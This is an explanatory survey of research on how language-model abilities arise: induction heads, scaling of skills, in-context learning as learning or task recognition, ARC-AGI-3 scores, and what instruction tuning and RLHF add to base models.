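Aoyama and colleagues asked whether the moment of formation could be predicted from the training settings. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on ordinary English web text and added published models with up to 7 billion. They varied the context size *C*, which is the number of tokens in each passage, and the batch size *B*, the number of passages the model processes before each update to its parameters. The number of updates before induction heads formed was close to

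*U* = 574,000 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62).

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per update, the prediction is about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 passages of the same length, it is about 780 updates, or about 410 million tokens. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference.

They also generated artificial text with controlled amounts of repetition. Induction heads formed reliably if at least 10% of tokens repeated an earlier one and the same token followed both occurrences at least 30% of the time. If the following tokens matched only 10% of the time, no heads formed, however common the repeats were. An abrupt change can therefore happen at a predictable time and under known conditions, though researchers worked out this formula years after induction heads were discovered.

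Context length had a different effect in a simpler setting. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a two-layer transformer that matches items to labels. They proved that, under idealised conditions, 19 numbers are enough to describe its training, and found that three of these make up the induction head. One links each label to its item, another links the final item to the right label, and the third outputs that label. When only these three can change, the time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length takes about four times as much training.

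In the formula for English text, longer passages reduce the number of updates. Aoyama and colleagues' explanation of a similar conflict with another synthetic study probably applies here. A longer passage of real text contains more repeated pairs to learn from, and each update covers more tokens, whereas a longer prompt in the artificial task mainly adds wrong items to search through.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, looked for the source of the abruptness in the first of the two heads, which copies the previous token. They calculated the most probable attention pattern for a given number of training examples. With standard attention, this pattern jumped at around 300 examples from nearly equal weights on all tokens to a strong preference for the previous one. Physicists call such a jump a first-order transition; melting ice is an example. Linear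 attention, a simplified version, began to use the context through a continuous, second-order transition, then shifted gradually towards copying. Ordinary training gave the same contrast. Whether copying appears abruptly therefore depends partly on the formula that sets the attention weights, not only on the task.

Abilities that depend on several attention heads appear at less predictable times. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed published models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random starting points. When the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability of the right answer stayed near zero and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, but earlier on average in larger models.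 Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

The researchers then took a model from just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with the patterns those heads would have just after it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the model's main limitation had been that its heads did not attend to the right tokens.

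The effect of size need not contradict Aoyama and colleagues' formula, because they measured when the first strong induction head appears, while Baherwani and colleagues measured when a model gets a particular answer right. Baherwani and colleagues' result also shows how abrupt learning during training can look like a threshold in size, if developers stop training after most large models have made the jump but before most small ones have.

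### How small jumps can add up to a smooth curve

A network's total loss can fall smoothly even if the network learns many things abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain why in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, which gives a mathematical form to Gwern's suggestion that smooth curves average over many separate breakthroughs. They assume that predicting text takes many separate skills, that a model either has or lacks each one, and that it learns the most frequently needed ones first.

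Suppose the *k*th most common skill is needed on a share of tokens proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. A model that has learned the *n* most common skills still does badly on tokens that need the others. Adding up those shares gives an avoidable loss roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to model size, so the loss follows a smooth power law in size, as researchers observe.

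With α = 1, for example, the first skill removes about 61% of the avoidable loss, while the 101st removes about 0.006%. Both skills are all-or-nothing, but only learning the first would be visible on a graph of total loss. This fits the contrast between induction heads, which help wherever text repeats itself, and arithmetic, which few passages need.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks. In each, a network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones, and some tasks were much more common than others. The network learned each task suddenly, but its average loss followed a smooth power law. The steps are visible in the overall loss when there are fewer skills to learn. When Baherwani and colleagues trained a small transformer on a puzzle with 16 separate rules, the total loss had long flat stretches and sharp drops.

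The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on each of about ten million tokens in models of several sizes. The loss on some tokens fell at one model size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest this is because most tokens depend on many skills. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, since skills that improve gradually would produce the same pattern.

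*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training steps. It proposes an alternative in which models learn skills one after another, like falling dominoes. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still builds on the original theory, explaining that larger models gain less when text is scarce because rereading the same text doesn't supply new rare skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who measured a language model's loss separately for different groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

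On this account, a single skill that improves prediction across most text should cause a visible bump in the loss curve, as induction heads do. Many rarer skills could each appear abruptly without visibly changing it.

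## Whether in-context learning is a general learning algorithm

An induction head only continues patterns that already occur in the text. A model that picks up a new task from examples must do something more, and researchers disagree about what. It might contain a general learning algorithm, a single procedure that infers almost any rule from examples and applies it to a new case. This would be the closest thing in a language model to Merge, the operation that Berwick and Chomsky put at the core of human language, because one mechanism would make an unlimited range of tasks possible. Or the model might have learned a great many tasks during pre-training and use the examples only to identify which one the user wants. In that case, few-shot prompting could work only for tasks the model had learned from its training text.

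### Learning unseen functions

The cleanest evidence that in-context learning is a learning algorithm comes from transformers trained without any text. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues drew 20 hidden weights at random for each prompt. Each example in the prompt gave 20 input numbers and an output, calculated by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. A transformer with 9.5 million parameters then had to predict the output for a new input. Because the weights changed with every prompt, the model had to infer them from the examples.

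The standard method for this problem is least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Without noise, it can recover 20 weights exactly from 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, compared with about 1 for always answering zero.

Memorization can't explain this. Training included 32 million sets of weights, but even if the model had stored them all and used the best match for each prompt, its error would have been about 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 sets did about as well, although using the best match from those would have given an error of about 0.5.

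Garg and colleagues also trained transformers to learn small decision trees and simple neural networks from examples. On the trees, the transformer clearly outperformed standard algorithms. But each model learned functions from a family that the researchers had chosen and trained it on. As *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out, such a model looks from the outside like any other learning algorithm, since it takes in data and returns predictions. It is unusual in that training produced the algorithm. These experiments don't show whether training on ordinary text produces an algorithm that works across many families of functions.

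### A gradient step inside an attention head

Two groups tried to work out which algorithm these transformers use. One candidate is gradient descent, which developers use to train networks. It repeatedly changes the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A transformer's own parameters stay fixed while it answers, but it could still run gradient descent on a much smaller model of the examples in its prompt.

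Suppose the small model predicts *w* · *x*, where *w* is a list of weights and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. For examples (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), half the total squared error is

*L*(*w*) = ½ Σ (*w* · *x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

The gradient, which gives the direction of steepest increase, is Σ (*w* · *x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ. If all the weights start at zero, this is −Σ *y*ᵢ *x*ᵢ. One step of size η in the opposite direction therefore gives

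*w* = η Σ *y*ᵢ *x*ᵢ,

and the prediction for a new input *q* is

*w* · *q* = η Σ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *q*).

An attention head can compute exactly this sum. To set its weights, it compares a vector from the current token, called the query, with one from each earlier token, called the key. What it copies from an earlier token is called the value. Let the query be *q*, the keys *x*ᵢ and the values *y*ᵢ. A linear attention head uses each comparison *x*ᵢ · *q* directly as a weight, so it outputs Σ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *q*), and a fixed scaling factor supplies η. (Standard attention also converts the comparisons into positive weights that add up to one.)

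Take two examples, *x*₁ = (1, 0) with *y*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = (0, 1) with *y*₂ = 3, and let η = 1. For the new input *q* = (1, 1), both comparisons equal 1, so the head outputs 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5. This is correct because the weights that fit both examples are (2, 3).

One step works here because the two inputs don't overlap. If the second example is (1, 1) with output 5, the weights (2, 3) still fit both examples, but one step gives *w* = (7, 5). These weights predict 12 for the input (1, 1), although the prompt gives the output as 5. Fixing this takes more steps or a better method.

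Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a linear attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. They then trained a single layer on regression problems and found that, after a correction for scale, its parameters closely matched the ones they had worked out by hand. The trained layer also made the same errors as one step of gradient descent on inputs larger than any in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of this kind can do no better than one such step.

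Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model with inputs and outputs in separate tokens, as in ordinary text. The model first learned to copy neighbouring tokens together, and then its performance jumped to that of one step of gradient descent. Induction heads need a similar copying step, so the two mechanisms may share that part.

Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent, and von Oswald and colleagues could match them only with an improved version that also transforms the inputs at each layer. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) proved that a transformer can carry out either a gradient step or an update of an exact regression method. In its experiments, a trained 16-layer transformer agreed closely with least squares and much less well with one gradient step. The best-matching method changed with the model's depth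 and the noise in the data, and large models came close to the best possible statistical estimate. Training seems to produce the best method that a network of a given size can run, which for a very shallow network is gradient descent.

### Selecting a task that the model already knows

The main rival account came first. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), a document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that determines what kind of text follows what. A model that predicts documents well has to infer the concept from the words so far, and it can do the same with a prompt:

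p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the concepts the model has learned.

In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. Suppose there are only two possible concepts, giving a nationality and giving an occupation, and both are equally likely at first. If "German" and "Indian" are each 20 times as likely under the nationality concept, the odds after two examples are 400 to 1 for nationality, and the model answers "Polish". The model had already learned in training that Curie was Polish, and the examples only indicated that this was the fact to give.

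Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples such a model makes the best possible predictions, if the right concept is distinct enough from the others. This holds even though prompts differ from ordinary documents, since a biography rarely jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. But the proof assumes that the training data included the right concept, so it doesn't cover a new kind of task.

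In their experiments on artificial text, both transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, learned in context, whereas Chan and colleagues found that recurrent networks failed to do so with handwritten characters. Transformers may therefore be necessary for only some forms of in-context learning. Larger models in the artificial-text experiments also learned better from examples than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss, although Du and colleagues found that language models with equal loss usually perform alike.

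The Bayesian account and the learning-algorithm account overlap. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes that the hidden concept can be anything from a writing style to the weights in a regression problem. Inferring a style means choosing from a list, but when the concept can be any possible set of 20 weights, inferring it is the same as learning the function from scratch. This is how Akyürek and colleagues could find both least squares and Bayesian behaviour in one model. The disagreement is about how wide a range of concepts a language model can infer, and whether that range includes rules that its training text never illustrated.

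### Wrong labels

Researchers can test this in language models by giving them examples with wrong labels. The task might be, for instance, to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative, with positive scored as 1 and negative as −1. In the formula for one gradient step, reversing every label reverses the prediction, and random labels make it close to a guess. A model that only needs to recognise the task can ignore which label each review has, because the reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" already show what the task is.

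*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that random labels worked about as well as correct ones in experiments with models including GPT-J, an openly published base model. Accuracy was much worse when the researchers replaced every example review with a copy of the review to be classified and labeled the copies at random. The models evidently used the examples, but mostly for something other than the pairing of reviews with labels.

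That result doesn't extend to every task. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) measured sensitivity to wrong labels on 17 datasets and found that it ranged from slightly below zero, where wrong labels helped a little, to 0.815 on a hate speech dataset. With this much variation, an average across tasks is a poor guide to any one of them.

It therefore helps to distinguish recognising a task from learning one. A model can recognise a task from examples that look like it, but to learn one it needs the right output with each input. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) calls the first "skill recognition" and explains it with the Bayesian formula of Xie and colleagues. A model may well do both, and the balance may change with its size.

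Reversed labels distinguish recognition from learning better than random labels do, because recognition and learning then lead to opposite answers. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, reversed the labels on eight datasets and tested copies of OLMo3, an open model family, from different points in pre-training. On a set of film reviews, the small models used the usual meaning of the labels, while the large ones often followed the examples. This is better evidence of learning, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that can already judge reviews and handle opposites could recognise the combination without learning anything new.

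### From regression to language models

There are good reasons to doubt that language models learn in context by gradient descent, the mechanism von Oswald and colleagues found in small transformers. They trained those transformers directly on regression problems, whereas language models train on text, where rows of matched inputs and outputs are rare. They suggested that language models work similarly, but said their findings were limited to small models and simple problems, and that gradient descent might be only one of several mechanisms.

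The simplest version of the idea also can't explain why the order of the examples matters. The sum Σ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *q*) is the same in any order, but the answers of real language models can change when someone shuffles the examples. Xie and colleagues saw the same effect in their artificial data. A procedure that takes one gradient step per example could depend on the order, so order effects don't rule out every version of the idea. But the results with random labels suggest that much of what few-shot prompting does isn't regression of any kind.

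A model may also use more than one method within a task. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), Daniels, Davis and colleagues trained small transformers on interleaved pieces of several number sequences. Each sequence followed its own hidden rule, and a label showed which one was about to resume. The models needed the label to predict the first item after it, but they could predict the second by working out from the first which sequence had resumed. They learned to predict the second item much earlier in training than the first, and they used separate circuits for the two. The researchers found a similar gap when they tested copies of a language model, saved during training, on a translation task. The model could continue an answer correctly before it could reliably begin one.

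### Memorising or generalising

The number of tasks in the training data seems to strongly affect which strategy a network learns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies this with sequences of symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. A transformer trains on sequences from *K* sources, each with its own probabilities for which symbol follows which. It can then predict the next symbol either by identifying which source produced the sequence and using that source's memorised probabilities, or by counting how often one symbol follows another in the prompt, which also works for sources it wasn't trained on.

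The network memorised the sources when there were few of them, but when there were enough, it skipped memorisation and switched abruptly to counting during training. Garg and colleagues used 10,000 sets of weights, which was evidently enough for linear functions. So a gradual change in the variety of the data can cause a general method for one family of tasks to appear abruptly. But each of these thresholds applies to only one family of tasks, and none of the experiments shows a single level of variety at which a network becomes able to learn everything.

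In full-sized language models, the change may not be permanent. Wen and colleagues gave OLMo3-32B sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the pattern answers 4. After 2.17 trillion tokens of pre-training, the model got 81% of such questions right. After 2.19 trillion it got none right, and after 2.21 trillion it was back to 81.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary tests barely changed.

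These swings also appeared in the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so they are not an effect of all-or-nothing scoring. Averaging the parameters of five saved copies of the model reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues think that general circuits compete with simpler ones for limited space in the network, and that the most recent training data may determine which prevail. This is still a hypothesis, although they also report that choosing the data carefully can make the behaviour steadier.

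Whether the swings coincide across tasks matters more here. If a single general learning algorithm were switching on and off, a saved copy of the model that followed the examples on one dataset should follow them on the others too. The correlation between datasets was usually low, although it was higher in the larger models. In-context learning is hard to describe as a single unlock because, on present evidence, a language model has many ways of using examples. Some of these amount to real learning, and larger models rely on the general ones more often.

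### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

Most of these studies use small networks or simple tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation built a much harder test made up of games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games avoid language, numbers and cultural symbols, and each has several levels that build on one another. ARC Prize keeps most of the games private, and included a game only if at least two of ten people solved it the first time they saw it.

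The score depends on how quickly a player learns. For each completed level, the test divides a typical successful human's number of actions by the model's and squares the result, so a model that needs twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more. In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that sends the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

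A model has to work out the rules from what it has seen and written during the game, so the result is strong evidence that some current systems can learn unfamiliar rules in context. Scores depend heavily on how much of the game stays in the context. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its private reasoning between moves and summarise old moves instead of losing them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on a private set with similar settings. In one such run, it needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels.

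ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even on games the AI could solve. The finding resembles a proposal in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) that a model may search through separate hypotheses as its prompt grows, and change its behaviour suddenly when it switches between them.

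But these scores are weak evidence about whether pre-training alone creates a general learner, because the models had also learned to reason through reinforcement learning. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that in March 2026 base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, an older and easier test of the same kind, while reasoning models did well. A reasoning model can write down a guess about a rule, test it with a move and correct it. The general method may therefore lie largely in that written procedure rather than in what attention heads do with a list of examples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to combined work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

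Reasoning training also makes it easier to prepare a model for a particular kind of test. A developer can have the model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and then train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. After millions of puzzles, a new one may closely resemble some the model has already trained on. ARC Prize believes that this happened with its two earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended it. When Google's Gemini 3 was solving one of those puzzles, its reasoning used the test's number code for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned.

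Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It also did worse than Opus 4.8 on a Witness game that combined rules in an unusual way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game might be an isolated setback, and Ning later agreed that the gains on Witness were broader than that game suggested. These results don't show that Anthropic trained on similar games, but a higher score on one format can't show how general the learning is. ARC Prize says that Astra's score is not proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

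### Experiments that could settle it

Researchers could test whether in-context learning is general by giving a base model examples of rules invented at random after its training ended. The rules should come from very different families, such as spelling changes, artificial grammars and small games. Researchers would then increase the number of examples and measure how close the model comes to the best possible learner for each family, as Garg and colleagues did for linear functions. A general learner should improve on every family, while a model that mainly selects known tasks should do well where the rule resembles something in its training text and level off elsewhere.

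Researchers would also need to remove the attention heads that a model needs for one family of tasks. If all the families share one mechanism, this should damage the model's in-context learning on the others but leave what it has memorised mostly intact. Researchers could also train several models of the same size on text with different levels of task variety, to see whether in-context learning spreads to all the families at about the same level of variety or at a different level for each.

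For reasoning models, the most useful comparison would be between a base model and a copy of it trained with reinforcement learning only on mathematics. If the trained copy learned new kinds of games much faster, practice on similar games could not be the reason.

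## Whether instruction tuning adds an ability or exposes one

Instruction tuning happens after pre-training, so researchers can tune one base model in different ways and compare the results. This makes it easier to find what causes instruction following than what causes in-context learning. Early experiments seemed to show that tuning worked only on very large models. Later ones suggest that it mostly exposes abilities the base model already has, although it changes more than the style of the answers.

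### A size threshold that moved

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues tuned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on 62 existing datasets. They wrote ten templates for each dataset to turn its examples into instructions, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. They sorted the datasets into 12 types of task, and to test the model on one type, they trained a copy without it. The tuned model, FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Models trained without the instructions, or with only the dataset's name in their place, did much worse on new tasks, so practice on many tasks doesn't explain the result by itself.

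Wei and colleagues then repeated the tuning at five model sizes. It improved performance on new types of task in models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but reduced it in models with 8 billion or fewer. They suggested that the small models had used up their capacity on the 40 or so training tasks. This looked like a size threshold, and the 2022 paper on emergent abilities listed it as an example.

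A month after FLAN, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, reported gains in much smaller models. Their main model, T0, had 11 billion parameters and did at least as well as GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task T0 hadn't trained on. A version with 3 billion parameters also improved. They offered two possible reasons why their result differed from FLAN's. They had started from T5, a model that first learned to fill in missing text and only later to continue it. Their instructions were also more varied, because 36 volunteers had written them.

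*Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung et al., Google, 2022) describes Flan-T5, a version of T5 instruction-tuned on about 1,800 tasks. All five model sizes improved, including the smallest, which had 80 million parameters, though the larger ones gained more. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 52% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, compared with 44% for GPT-3.

Within about a year, the smallest model known to benefit from instruction tuning went from somewhere between 8 and 68 billion parameters to 80 million or fewer. FLAN's threshold applied to one method and one family of models, and a forecaster who treated it as fixed would have been badly wrong. The base model and the tuning data both changed, so nobody showed which change mattered more.

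Neither FLAN nor T0 did well on tests of finishing a sentence, which a base model already does without tuning. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks. On one of them, T0's typical score rose from 34% to 58% when the researchers removed the instructions from the prompt. These results would be expected if tuning mainly shows a model which task the user wants.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

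Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. They used the three stages that became the standard recipe for RLHF:

1. The contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers or the contractors themselves. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses.
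2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every response a score.
3. The tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning made responses with high scores more likely.

The reward model learns scores that predict the contractors' choices. If responses A and B have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is

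1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points about 95%.

In the third stage, the model might drift towards strange text that the reward model scores too highly, so the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward for moving away from the model produced by imitation. The penalty is 0.02 times the natural logarithm of how much more probable a response has become, so a response that is now 1,000 times as likely loses about 0.14 points. They also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text to limit the damage to other abilities.

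The final tuning run used about 1.6% as much computing power as pre-training, according to Ouyang and colleagues' figures, though Davidson and colleagues' estimate was lower. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argues that so little training can teach few new abilities, and suggests that it "unlocks" ones GPT-3 already had. But the size of a training run is only indirect evidence, because a well-prepared model can learn new abilities quickly.

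### What raters liked and what tests measured

The contractors rated the models' responses to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples meant to make it follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

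Ouyang and colleagues checked the obvious objections and found similar preferences among new raters who had produced none of the training data, and among raters who judged responses to prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The prompted version of GPT-3 may still have been a weak baseline, because its prompt came from a competition between two of the researchers, who spent an hour each.

A rater's preference is also a different thing from ability, as the same models' scores on standard tests make clear. These are scores without examples in the prompt:

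| Test | GPT-3, 175B | RLHF without the original text, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues (%) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 55.2 |
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (overlap with the answer, out of 100) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 45.5 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or arithmetic (overlap, out of 100) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
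| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 25.8 |

The small model that raters preferred to GPT-3 was far worse than GPT-3 on all four tests. It gave people more of what they asked for, but it hadn't gained the abilities that come with a hundred times as many parameters.

The full-size model also scored lower than GPT-3 on three of the tests, a loss that OpenAI calls the alignment tax. Much of this loss disappeared when the prompt contained examples. With them, InstructGPT scored 33.3 on DROP, against 35.3 for GPT-3, and the two were level on SQuADv2. Tuning apparently made some abilities harder to elicit without destroying them.

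On a test of whether a film review is positive, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 59% zero-shot and 84% with examples. An instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 81% zero-shot and still 84% with examples. Tuning therefore improved the zero-shot score nearly as much as examples did, but barely changed the score when examples were given.

Truthfulness is a harder case. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the largest model's share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 69% after instruction tuning. The test can't show whether the model already knew the right answers and stopped repeating popular mistakes, or learned to be more cautious.

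*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports a task on which model size made a large difference but instruction tuning gave no visible help. The models had to remove offensive words from a sentence, following written feedback. The largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the largest InstructGPT 35.6%, while the smaller versions of both stayed below 9%.

### How little tuning is enough

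If tuning only exposes abilities, a very small amount should be enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. They tuned LLaMa, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, most of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and used no reinforcement learning.

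Raters preferred LIMA's response to GPT-4's, or judged the two equal, for 43% of 300 test prompts. This is weak evidence about the effect of tuning, because the two models had different base models. A fairer comparison is with a copy of LLaMa that Zhou and colleagues tuned on 52,000 examples from an existing collection, about 50 times as many as LIMA's. Raters tended to prefer LIMA. LIMA also handled 16 of 20 prompts that were unlike anything in its tuning data. A smaller model improved when it was tuned on more varied prompts and better responses, but not when it was tuned on more examples of the same kind.

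*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared a tuned model with its base model, the version before tuning, token by token. The tuned model answered 1,000 questions. At each point in an answer, the base model was given the question and the answer so far, and its ranking of possible next tokens was compared with the tuned model's choice. That choice was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most often were words such as "However" and "Thank", or parts of refusals. The models usually agreed on the tokens that stated facts.

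These percentages understate the difference. In an answer of 200 tokens, the base model's first choice would differ about 45 times, and any of those choices could change the rest of the answer. The base model also predicted each token from the tuned model's preceding words, not its own. The two models disagreed most near the beginning of the answer, where the wording determines whether the text answers the question or adds another question to a list. So the result is good evidence that the base model had the knowledge, but much weaker evidence that it could have written the answer alone.

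Lin and colleagues therefore also tried prompting base models without any tuning. Their prompt, URIAL, contains a general description of an assistant and three examples with polished answers. With this prompt, strong base models such as Llama-2-70B matched or beat their developers' tuned versions in the researchers' own evaluation.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt and colleagues tuned models on good responses without the instructions. Ordinary instruction tuning teaches the probability of a response given an instruction, but this method can directly teach only which responses are probable in general. The models still followed instructions after this tuning. Since the tuning data didn't show which response belonged to which request, the models must have learned that connection in pre-training.

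In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues argued more broadly that most supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. They based this on more than a thousand experiments on base and tuned models. On their account, instruction tuning lets a model use in-context learning when the prompt contains a description of the task instead of examples. This fits the film-review scores well, but it explains less than it seems to because researchers still dispute what in-context learning consists of.

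Base models could follow some instructions without instruction tuning, as gradualists would expect. When rpglover64 (2023) asked *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model* during such tuning, a forum user called Jozdien replied with a simple prompt that made base GPT-3 answer a question, though after a few lines the model began to repeat itself and invent new questions. GPT-3's accuracy also depended on wording. Sanh and colleagues gave it ten versions of a yes-or-no question about whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing would get 50% right, and GPT-3 got 59% with one version but typically about 53% with the other nine.

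### What the superficial view leaves out

Prompting doesn't fully replace tuning. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on more base models with MT-Bench, which pairs each question with a follow-up. The prompted models came close on the first question, but only Llama-2-70B and one other matched their official tuned versions. The prompted models did significantly worse on the follow-up, perhaps because URIAL contains no example of a longer conversation. But teaching conversation can take few examples. Zhou and colleagues greatly improved LIMA's conversational ability by adding 30 dialogues to its training data. The 2024 paper also found that a base model could follow instructions without any examples, given suitable settings for picking each next token.

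*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that a conversational style isn't enough for reasoning. The paper compared a copy of Llama-3 8B tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with copies tuned on 1,000 examples of a particular task. The specialised copies did far better on school maths and multi-step questions. This refutes the idea that one general style brings out everything a model can do. But a thousand maths problems is very little training, so the result is compatible with the view that the model already had most of the mathematical ability and needed a different kind of tuning to bring it out.

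Other evidence suggests that tuning changes how a model works internally. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites Wu and colleagues' finding that attention heads in tuned models pick up relationships involving the instruction that those in base models don't. The paper adds that base and tuned models process repeated information differently. These findings count against calling the effect of tuning "superficial", but a change in processing isn't necessarily a new ability. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Ren and colleagues altered what models knew. They concluded that tuning connects instructions to existing knowledge and doesn't supply new knowledge.

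*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared several base models with their tuned versions on statistical knowledge about populations. Overall, every tuned model did at least as well as its base model, though scores rose from zero on a number of tasks and fell on a few. A rise from zero could mean that tuning added an ability, or that the base model had the ability but never answered in the form the test requires. Researchers can't tell which from these scores unless they also test the base model with a good prompt.

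### ChatGPT

Instruction following reached programmers almost two years before it reached the public. According to OpenAI, an early InstructGPT was available in January 2021 through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. The InstructGPT models became the API's default a year later. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 as a free web page where anyone could type to a similar model. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

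Test scores show no comparable jump when ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT came from the GPT-3.5 series, whose base model, code-davinci-002, had already been available to programmers for months. Chung and colleagues measured that model at about 68% on MMLU, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report later listed GPT-3.5 at 70%. The base model therefore had nearly all of the improvement over GPT-3's 44% before ChatGPT was released.

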